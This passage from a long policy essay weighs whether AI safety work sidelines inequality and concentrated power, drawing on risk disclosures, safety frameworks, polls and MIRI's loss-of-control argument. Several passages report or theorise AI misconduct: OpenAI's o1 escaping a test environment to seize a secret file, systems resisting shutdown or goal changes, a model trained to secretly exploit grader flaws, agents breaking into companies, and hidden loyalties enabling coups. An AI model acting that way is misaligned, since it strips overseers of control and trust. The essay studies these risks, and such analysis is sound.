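| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 62% |
| Power centralisation | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 85% |
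| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | 15% |

Across all the risks with usable estimates, the number of companies that acknowledged a risk was not clearly related to how severe experts thought it was.

Social concerns are among both the most and the least acknowledged risks in the developers' figures, which complicates the complaint that they are treated as secondary. Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination, while only two acknowledged misalignment, the opposite of what we would expect if companies put technical dangers first. But only one acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and none acknowledged power centralisation.

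A better explanation may be that companies write about harms that could cost them money. Saeri and colleagues think their results fit earlier research, which found that when companies could choose what to disclose, they reported risks to their own finances and left out risks to markets, institutions and the public. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race can expect a lawsuit. So can a company that leaks personal data, a risk that nine of the 13 developers acknowledged.

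Nine also acknowledged the "devaluation of human creativity", but many of these passages may be about the company's own legal risk rather than about artists, because most of the researchers' search terms for that category were about copyright and training data.

Misalignment and power centralisation are very different dangers, but in both cases most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and few laws would make the company pay for it. A large technology company has another reason not to write about its own power, since regulators could quote the passage in a competition case. Google has lost two major antitrust cases in American courts since 2024.

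The study covers what companies publish, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it or mention it without acting on it. The sample also omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because none of them had listed shares when the researchers drew it. This particularly affects the table's figure for power centralisation, which would probably not be zero if the sample included these developers. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* counts seizures of power and economic disruption among the main dangers of AI, and includes AI companies among those who might seize power.

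### What developers must test for

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks have more practical effect than an annual report because a test result can delay a release or lead to stronger safeguards.

In 2025, the AI safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no thresholds for job losses, inequality or concentrated power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered the same areas as Anthropic's, plus cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and signs of misalignment.

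OpenAI said it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Concentrated power could meet several of these conditions, since it would be severe and, in the worst case, impossible to undo. But it is hard to measure. A tester can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have a biologist grade the answer, but no set of questions can establish whether the model's owner will come to dominate an economy. In this version of the framework, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the abilities most relevant to politics, and left it to other policies.

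This is a reasonable way to design tests, but it favours dangers that a laboratory can measure. Some risks from concentrated power could be tested in the same way. Testers can check whether a model obeys unlawful orders from an official, or look for the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. Anthropic has begun to address the problem in training. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But a written instruction is weaker than a threshold, because no release depends on whether the model follows it.

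The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

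They must also look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale. The code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power.

The code therefore addresses social concerns but treats them differently from loss of control. A developer must treat loss of control as relevant to its most capable model, but it can stop considering concentrated power once it concludes that the model poses no large-scale risk of that kind. The developer is then judging its own power, although the EU's AI Office can challenge its conclusion.

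The Delphi panel also held developers somewhat less responsible for social risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated general-purpose developers' responsibility for dealing with misalignment at 4.9, power centralisation at 4.2, and inequality and unemployment at 4.0. These scores are all high, but the gap makes sense because only a developer can retrain its model, whereas governments can tax profits, enforce competition law and pay for schools. A short list of tests for developers would be less worrying if governments were clearly dealing with the risks it leaves out.

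### Research and money

Critics often describe safety and ethics as separate worlds, and there is evidence for this. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language technology between 2020 and 2025. They report that more than 80% of collaborations were within one community. If the communities were the same size and researchers chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half. Most links between the two communities depend on a few people, since roughly 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of those links.

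The separation between the two communities does not prove that either is treated as secondary. Conference papers are also a poor measure of overall attention to social concerns. Research on algorithmic bias often appears at machine-learning conferences, but work on competition policy, wages and the abuse of state power usually appears in law, economics and political science journals. A count of machine-learning papers would also miss Carvalho's essay.

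Some researchers have tried to bring the communities together. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford University between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes its aim as reducing both present and future harms.

In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) proposed shared research topics. The group included alignment specialists and people who work on social media and democracy. They acknowledged that different priorities had led to conflict in the past, but found significant overlap in the outcomes they wanted. One workshop and one agenda are a small sample, and the people who join such projects are those most willing to cooperate.

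Funding is harder to compare. On the technical side, Britain's £100 million was a large sum for a new field. Open Philanthropy, long a leading charitable funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Social concerns also have wealthy supporters. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a group led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network promised $500 million over five years to give people outside the technology industry more influence over AI.

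These announcements cannot be added up for a fair comparison, because some cover one year and others five, and pledged money may not have been spent. "Public interest" funding also covers work such as using AI in schools and supporting artists, so only part of it pays for research on inequality or power. AI companies may spend more on safety than any of these sums, and they rarely publish a breakdown. Still, the figures cast doubt on the idea that fear of extinction attracts all the charitable money.

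### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on human extinction may prevent people from dealing with the dangers AI poses to society today. One of the three is a vice president at Google, so the argument also has support within the industry. Chen reports a more suspicious version, in which AI companies encourage fear of future machines to distract the public from their stake in selling current ones.

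Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm such as bias, or as a benefit, and then asked them how worried they were about different dangers.

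Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but left their concern about bias and similar immediate harms as strong as before. If the critics were right, that concern should have fallen. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim. But reading a few headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage. The design also let participants be very concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill this year must choose. The Delphi study's top-three question did force a choice, and dangers to society ranked high. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality ranked just behind power centralisation, and level with or slightly ahead of dangerous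 capabilities.

Attitudes don't show how governments divide money and legal protection, so the distraction claim also needs to be tested against what governments decide. The early record is mixed. The Bletchley summit focused on the most capable models, which Vallor and Luger criticized. But President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit opened, combined technical rules for frontier models with measures on housing, work and education. In that case, alarm about advanced AI may have helped put social concerns on the agenda.

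Later decisions went against social concerns more clearly. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In its AI plan that July, the Trump administration told the US standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. In June 2026 EU governments approved a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, as part of a law to simplify regulation. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where discrimination is a central worry. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were already in force.

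All three decisions support the complaint that governments put social concerns second, but they are much weaker evidence that talk of extinction is to blame. Britain wanted to concentrate on crime and national security. The Trump administration regarded the topics it removed as ideological, and it had also rolled back its predecessor's safety rules. EU governments were responding to companies that found the rules too burdensome. In the American and European cases, at least, the wish for faster growth and less regulation seems to have competed with social concerns more than talk of extinction did, and it is also an obstacle for people worried about misalignment.

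Better surveys would not settle this. An expert may rank power centralisation among the top three dangers and still think the next million pounds should go to cybersecurity, because its remedies are clearer. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which measures would work or what they would cost. Voters can likewise worry deeply about jobs but choose a candidate for other reasons. An applicant in the EU whom a hiring algorithm rejects this month can turn to older laws against discrimination, but will have to wait at least another year for the AI Act's rules on such systems, despite having the support of most experts and much of the public.

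## Does the danger of losing control of AI put these concerns second?

Some safety researchers agree that concentrated power would be terrible but still rank it below loss of control. They expect people to lose control of advanced AI before anyone can use it to rule, and they think this loss of control would kill or disempower rich and poor alike. If they are right, who owns the AI matters only if somebody can control it.

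### The argument from scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, which Soares defined in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. He said the most likely result of creating it is that everyone on the planet dies. The book limits its prediction to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site.

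Soares starts from the point that AI developers understand how training adjusts a model's numerical settings, but not why the finished settings make the model behave as it does. When a model misbehaves, they can't find and fix a faulty line of code as they could in ordinary software. Training a model to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise but accidentally failed to start one of the servers the model had to attack. The model got out of the test environment, started the server and added a command that made the server hand over the secret file.

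MIRI's *The Problem* extends this reasoning to superintelligence. A persistent system has a reason to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off, because either would make the goal harder to achieve. It also has a reason to acquire energy and materials that people need to live. It could harm people without hating them, just as builders clear weeds from a construction site without hating the weeds. If it were far cleverer than people, it would probably win any conflict with them.

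None of these steps depends on who owns the AI. A careful democratic government and a dictator would use the same training methods, and neither would control the result. MIRI writes that if you build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), you don't have it, because "the ASI has you." The institute therefore rejects the idea that the right people must build ASI before the wrong ones do, and wants a worldwide halt.

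Some people who accept this argument also doubt that a superintelligence could serve a single ruler. Suppose a billionaire tells an obedient one to make Mars habitable. If it follows the words literally, it might dismantle the Earth for materials. Adding exceptions helps only a little, because the system would still have to guess the owner's view on thousands of trade-offs, such as whether to cut down half a forest to finish a few months sooner. If it could predict the owner's answers, it could also influence them by how it phrased the questions. To serve the owner well, it would have to care about what the owner would want after careful thought. Building such a system for one person may be almost as hard as building one that cares about everyone, so most attempts at personal rule would also kill the would-be ruler.

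This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could rule through a superintelligence, but a dictator could manage without one. AI that reads everyone's messages and drones that fire on command might be enough, and both are much easier to build than a system that could overpower humanity. Their owner could also correct mistakes as they appeared. Power could therefore become concentrated before loss of control was possible.

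The argument's strength also depends on how likely loss of control is. Lawfare's review of the book gives reasons to think that superintelligence is possible: some companies plan to build it, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. These reasons don't show that people would lose control of it. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at 90% or more unless governments act soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance within 20 years, but he has also said he personally thinks the risk is above 50%.

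Ownership of superintelligence matters in at most one future in ten if the chance of losing control is 90%, but it could matter in as many as nine in ten if that chance is 10%. So someone can believe extinction would be the worst outcome and still expect ownership to matter in most futures.

Ownership also matters before anyone builds a superintelligence. The halt that MIRI wants would require governments to overrule some of the world's richest companies. If those companies had already captured their regulators, a halt would be much less likely.

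### Can safety research leave society for later?

Safety researchers once treated the two dangers as separate. The Future of Life Institute (2015), which works on catastrophic risks from technology, acknowledged that oppressive governments might use superintelligence for large-scale violence, but considered this risk "fairly separate from the superintelligence control problem".

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that whether a technical advance makes humanity safer always depends on how people use it. A model that reliably obeys its user will also help a user who wants to build dangerous AI. Tools for examining a model's internal workings help developers improve it, which can speed up a race between them. And when researchers find better ways to make AI do what people want, companies quickly use them in products.

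Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, is a good example. MIRI calls it the most important alignment technique in today's systems, and it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use and so easier to sell. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) goes further than Critch. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including an easier path to dangerous technologies, whether or not the system ever escapes control. On this view, much alignment work brings catastrophe closer.

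A safety researcher can accept Critch's examples and still put alignment first. If the most likely catastrophe is an AI that nobody can control, research on making AI obedient could reduce the total danger even though it would also help a dictator. Critch's examples show that safety work can do harm, but not that it does more harm than good. To decide that, a researcher has to answer a social question about who will end up controlling the obedient AI.

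Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that an AI takeover and a human one would follow similar steps. In both, developers build superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group that controls it. A government could face the same hacked weapons and deception in either case, so some defences would work against both. For instance, a test that could find a model's hidden loyalty to an executive might also find a hidden aim that nobody gave it.

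But loss of control and concentrated power have different causes. A reader who replied to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, objected to treating loss of control as an extension of power concentration, because loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers. The objection is fair, since training a model to obey its owner would stop it from acting against the owner but would not prevent a coup that the owner ordered.

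Loss of control and concentrated power can also arise from the same situation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told the podcast host Rodriguez about a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their smartest AIs, and about ten minds decide almost everything. Kokotajlo said that nobody can currently choose those minds' values, because nobody has solved the alignment problem. If somebody solved it, a few people would get to choose those values.

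The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether a catastrophe has to come from one overwhelming event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood.

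Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a country faces one major crisis each decade. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each one, its chance of collapse over fifty years is about 5%. If years of lesser harms have reduced its chance of surviving each crisis to 80%, its chance of collapse rises to 67%. Someone who compared each lesser harm separately with extinction would have dismissed them all as too small to matter.

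The weakness of Kasirzadeh's account is that societies also recover. Voters remove bad governments, courts award compensation, and engineers repair the systems that failed. The evidence that AI causes some of these lesser harms is much stronger than the evidence that they would combine into something irreversible. Still, that possibility is a reason not to judge every present harm by its immediate size alone.

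### What one more unit of work achieves

Even if losing control of AI would be the worse disaster, extra work on preventing it might achieve less than extra work on preventing extreme concentration of power. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening. Many people already work on loss of control, so another year of a researcher's time might remove 0.1% of that risk. Far fewer work on AI-driven concentration of power, so the same amount of work might remove 1% of that risk. These figures are all assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

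If a unit of work would lower either the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 9.99% or the chance of concentrated power from 10% to 9.9%, the second reduction is ten times as large. Work on concentrated power is then the better choice if that disaster would be more than a tenth as bad as losing control.

In general, the value of a unit of work is p × r × b, where p is the chance of the disaster, r is the share of that chance the work removes, and b is how bad the disaster would be. The table shows the example with some assumptions changed.

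| Assumption | How bad concentrated power must be, compared with losing control |
|---|---|
| The original example | More than a tenth as bad |
| Work on either danger removes 0.1% of its risk | Worse |
| Loss of control has a 90% chance, and concentrated power a 1% chance | More than nine times as bad |
| Work on concentrated power also removes 0.05% of the risk of losing control | More than a twentieth as bad |
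| Work on concentrated power adds 0.05% to the risk of losing control | More than three twentieths as bad |

The third row represents MIRI's view fairly well. If people lose control in nine futures out of ten, and power becomes concentrated in a tenth of the remaining futures, the chance of concentrated power is only 1%. It would then have to be far worse than extinction to deserve the next unit of work. The result therefore depends heavily on the probability of losing control, which is disputed.

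The tenfold advantage in the original example comes from how neglected this risk is. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce it, and even fewer doing so full time. In September 2025 it knew of just one public grant programme, worth $4 million, while Open Philanthropy had offered about ten times as much for technical safety research earlier that year. More money for reducing this risk was available privately.

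If each doubling of a field removes the same share of its risk, one more researcher achieves ten times as much in a field a tenth of the size. But two grant programmes are a poor measure of the two fields' sizes, and a field may also be small because nobody has found much useful to do in it. 80,000 Hours says there are not yet any interventions it would confidently direct many people towards, and advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. This suggests that the 1% might be realistic for a few well-placed people but too high for the next thousand.

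Waiting until alignment is solved to deal with concentrated power could be too late for some remedies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of them, including agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI starts improving itself rapidly. A company has a reason to accept limits on the winner while it doesn't know whether it will win, but not after it has won. In the formula, r could be 1% today and close to zero later, whereas some alignment research may become easier once researchers have more advanced systems to study. MIRI would object that with superintelligence there may be no chance to learn from mistakes.

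### How bad would rule by a few people be?

The comparison also depends on whether unchecked rule would be a tenth as bad as extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks it could lead to atrocities and cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI could make such a regime last much longer, because AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator died. A government that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

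Even kind rulers could do lasting damage if they never questioned their beliefs. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. When power is spread out, people who disagree can try other ways of living and show that the majority was wrong.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances possible. A ruler who could never lose power would also have less reason to censor or torture opponents, and might share enormous wealth with everyone. But people who seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish to begin with, and secure rulers would face no consequences if they stopped caring about others.

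Moral views matter here as much as predictions. Someone who cares mostly about whether future people exist and live comfortably might consider a generous dictatorship far less than a tenth as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks freedom and self-government make up much of what is valuable in life could consider it more than half as bad. Experts on AI have no special authority to decide between these views.

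For inequality, suppose AI were certain to widen the gap between rich and poor, and a unit of work could remove 1% of that harm. That work would be a better choice than work on preventing loss of control only if the wider gap were more than a hundredth as bad as losing control. This condition is hard to meet if losing control means extinction. The 1% figure is also probably too optimistic, because governments, unions and economists already work on inequality. The case for extra effort is therefore much stronger for unchecked power than for inequality.

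### One developer or many?

Work to reduce one danger can make the other worse, as in the last row of the table. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce some AI risks. A company without competitors would have no commercial pressure to neglect safety. If a single country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one organisation had access to dangerous abilities, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

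The misuse argument is strong when a single attack could be catastrophic. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access to an AI system capable of such an attack independently has a 0.1% chance each year of using it for one. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 0.5% with five organisations and about 63% with a thousand. Wide access also helps defenders, who could use the same AI to find security flaws or develop vaccines, but they would have to stop nearly every attack.

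80,000 Hours replies that there are other ways to manage these risks, such as regulation, international agreements, better alignment techniques and AI tools that help people judge information. This is true in principle, but the vague US-Chinese guardrails and the White House accord are a discouraging start, though a safe monopoly on advanced AI is also untested.

A better reply from 80,000 Hours is that the process of concentrating power could itself be dangerous. If the winner of a race could rule everyone else, competitors would have more to fear from losing and might take greater risks or attack first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would raise the enmity between competitors, which would cause the leader to take fewer safety precautions. The world would have to survive the race before it could get the benefits of a monopoly.

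80,000 Hours also argues that many measures reduce both dangers. For example, it says that auditing a model's aims makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with those aims, and that sharing AI abilities more widely helps society defend itself. The argument works well for audits, which give nobody new abilities. It works less well for sharing, which 80,000 Hours supports only if developers can safeguard the models sufficiently. Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, and developers cannot take those models back.

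There are options between secrecy and open release. 80,000 Hours suggests giving trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, access to abilities that are too dangerous to share widely. A legislature could then check what ministers and companies were doing. Limited access would spread power to fewer people than open weights do, but would probably add much less to the risk of misuse.

Attempts to prevent loss of control can also concentrate power. MIRI wants an "off switch" for advanced AI, which would require tracking the relevant chips and restricting advanced work to a limited number of monitored, secured sites. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up Britain's AI safety institute, now campaigns to end the race to superintelligence, with governments mainly responsible for enforcement. If governments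 stopped all work on superintelligence, nobody would use it to rule, but officials who allowed some research to continue at secure sites would decide who could use the results.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends almost the opposite arrangement, with data centres spread across democratic countries and many parties able to use the most advanced AI. The two plans could be partly combined if several countries each hosted a few secure sites and let foreign inspectors monitor them, so that no single government controlled the off switch. This would be harder to negotiate than a national programme, and each extra site would be another place where someone could steal a model.

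Stronger government oversight involves a similar choice. It makes a takeover by a company less likely, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could make a takeover by officials easier. Any plan to supervise AI companies should therefore also specify who will oversee the officials responsible.

### Is it practical to work on this now?

People who accept all this may still think safety researchers should leave social concerns to others. Governments, courts, universities and campaign groups already work on inequality and the abuse of power, with far more money and experience than the AI safety field. They have had some success. 80,000 Hours notes that global income inequality is falling and that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

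This objection is convincing for tax, welfare and most labour policy, where a few more AI researchers would add little. It is less convincing for questions like whether a model has a hidden loyalty, which a court cannot answer without technical help. The past success of existing institutions is also only a partial guide to how well they would work in a society where AI does most of the work.

Another objection is that the problem may be impossible to solve. If one company gained an overwhelming lead, it could do whatever it liked. The people who stand to gain from concentrated power are also already powerful. 80,000 Hours replies that a broad alliance could form to prevent such concentration, since most other powerful people would lose too. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation, as decades of slow progress on climate change show. People may each leave the work to someone else,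 or they may not notice the danger in time.

But alignment may be just as hard. MIRI thinks it could take several generations of researchers, and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a working solution. People who believe this and still campaign for a halt accept that a low chance of success is worth pursuing when the stakes are high enough. They can't consistently dismiss work on concentrated power just because it is unlikely to succeed.

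Warnings about seizures of power could also do harm. 80,000 Hours worries that they could give ambitious people the idea, or set off a scramble in which each group tries to act before the others. An earlier warning about AI may have helped start the race it was meant to prevent. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

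80,000 Hours recommends using less provocative language, seeking advice from people with good judgement, and choosing work that would be of little use to someone plotting to seize power, such as audits and transparency rules. These precautions seem sensible. General warnings probably reveal little, because a would-be dictator can already see the appeal of an obedient army. A detailed plan for hiding a loyalty in a model would reveal more, and researchers could share it privately with the people who need to defend against it.

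### Should the safety movement widen its appeal?

Some safety campaigners now want to campaign on jobs, surveillance and corporate power too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement* reported on the idea in late 2025. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, said that climate campaigners had learned not to trust the industry or let it control the story.

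In April 2026, Celia Ford argued in Transformer that the safety movement was too small and insular to get what it wanted. A San Francisco protest that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long history of much larger protests. Yet an NBC News poll had found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a separate 2025 poll, extinction came last among every demographic group's worries about AI.

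Ford concluded that voters would take the risk of extinction more seriously if campaigners also dealt with the problems people already had. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Ford that problems with jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres are "symptoms" of a group of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. In McCoy's view, people worried about extinction have been trying to address the same underlying problem.

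Leicht, a writer on AI policy, had argued against such a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Leicht thinks a mass movement needs simple demands that stay the same, whereas the right safety policy changes with the technology. The main demand of a movement built around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been unworkable. Campaigners would also have to attract people who care more about jobs, inequality or the environment, and those people might take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that did little to prevent extinction.

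Leicht also fears for the movement's credibility. Leicht thinks senators rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because they believed public opposition was genuine. If wealthy safety funders had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it fake. Moderate groups also suffer when the public links them to extreme ones. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the language.

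The risk of violence is real. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had reportedly written about the danger of extinction from AI. PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. Ford thinks political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate campaigning led to few attacks on oil executives. That comparison is encouraging, but people might react differently to the claim that a few companies may soon kill everyone.

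Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow aims, such as artists campaigning on copyright or young people on child safety. Such groups can support particular laws without claiming to speak for AI safety. McCoy answers that Congress will deal with AI in any case and that organised groups will shape what it does, so if people worried about extinction stay out of politics, their concern will be left out.

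Several of Ford's readers worried about where a broader movement would lead. One feared that it would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, unable to influence a right-wing government, and suggested also appealing to the right on its own terms. Another objected to Ford's idea of centring the movement on people AI has already harmed, because extinction "maximally impacts everyone". This argument from scale may well be correct about who would die, but campaigners can't use it to work out whom they can persuade to take part.

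The November 2026 votes on data centres offer some evidence for both sides. They support McCoy's view that people will organise around local, immediate concerns, but also Leicht's warning, because the measures restricted buildings rather than AI. The fear of a partisan divide was also reasonable, since Democrats spent much more than Republicans on advertisements about data centres.

Yudkowsky and Soares have turned to public campaigning after many years of treating it as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders, who announced his data-centre bill the following month. People who fear extinction and people who fear billionaires can both support that bill. But if a developer convinced those who fear extinction that its AI was safe, those who fear billionaires would still want to know who controlled it, and the two groups would find it harder to agree on what should happen next.

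## What would change if inequality and power were central?

Most AI safety measures check whether a system does what its developer intends. If governments put concentrated power first, they would also check the developer and any official or company that buys the system. If they put inequality first, they would direct more of the income from AI to people who own none of it. Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed ways to do both through changes to AI models and the economy, and through national law and agreements between states. Some of these proposals would also reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, but others could increase it.

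### Models that can refuse their owners

An audit for hidden loyalties tests whether a model secretly serves someone. Anthropic researchers tried a similar exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. An auditor with only a customer's access might therefore miss a hidden loyalty.

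80,000 Hours considers both such audits and internal information security quite tractable. Internal security makes it harder for anyone inside a company to alter a model secretly. Both measures would also help prevent loss of control, but powerful people might remove them once they became inconvenient.

Developers could also train AI agents to obey the law even when their owners tell them to break it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), partly to stop people from using AI agents as henchmen. An agent that reliably followed the law would not have broken into real companies during a test, so this training would also lower the risk of losing control. The idea remains mostly a proposal, and a government could get around it by changing the law, as Hungary's did to allow facial recognition at Budapest's Pride march.

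Anthropic has tried a broader rule. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule is hard to apply because, as the document acknowledges, Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, and people may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. The document suggests imagining that 1,000 different people had sent the same message, and refusing the most dangerous requests even if only one in a million senders would misuse the answer. But a rule strict enough to stop one plotter would also hinder the many honest officials who need help drafting emergency orders.

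The constitution also says that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, argues that the rule therefore doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US defence department. If so, the rule is absent from the military, where a plotter would most need a model's help. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that calling the document a constitution risks obscuring who has power over Claude's behaviour. Anthropic can rewrite it alone, which a government usually can't do with its country's constitution.

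A rule that a model must not help anyone seize power, including its developer, could raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. A model that follows the rule should not seize power for itself, but it would have to judge its developer's orders and might also refuse a legitimate correction. Anthropic tries to avoid this by allowing Claude to decline a task but not to resist being retrained or switched off.

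### Spreading ownership and income

Competition regulators can block mergers, limit exclusive deals and make a dominant company share its resources. They have started to do this with AI. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic gave the investors some rights over the developers and required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' computing services. That September, a judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but did not make it sell its Chrome browser.

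More competition could make loss of control more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the risk. Competition law can also hinder caution, because an agreement between companies to slow down can look like a cartel. Governments could solve this by exempting safety agreements or by setting the pace of development themselves.

A tax on capital would deal with inequality more directly. Trammell and Patel want it to be global, so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their wealth. Past attempts at similar taxes are discouraging. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned companies from central parts of it. Most of the leading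 AI developers are American.

Governments could make everyone an owner instead of taxing owners. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a national fund each year, and that the fund make payments to every adult. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982.

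A dividend gives people money but no say in how a company behaves. If officials vote the shares, the fund could even concentrate power, because the government would help run the companies it regulates. The government would also lose money whenever it delayed a profitable but risky model.

Sharing the gains could still make a race safer. If competitors owned stakes in one another or all shared the winner's profits, losing would matter less to them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the leader is ahead by 0.3, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 raises the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.4.

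### Bargaining over data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes giving power to the people whose writing, research and art AI companies use. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The people who produce it then earn little, while companies that can collect and process huge amounts of it make most of the profit. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", one or a few organisations would control nearly all information and capital.

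One newspaper has little bargaining power because an AI company will hardly notice losing 0.1% of its training data, but a thousand newspapers acting together could withhold all their work. Under the proposal, journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would each join an organisation they trust to negotiate for them. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how the company uses the data, and limits on what the resulting AI may do.

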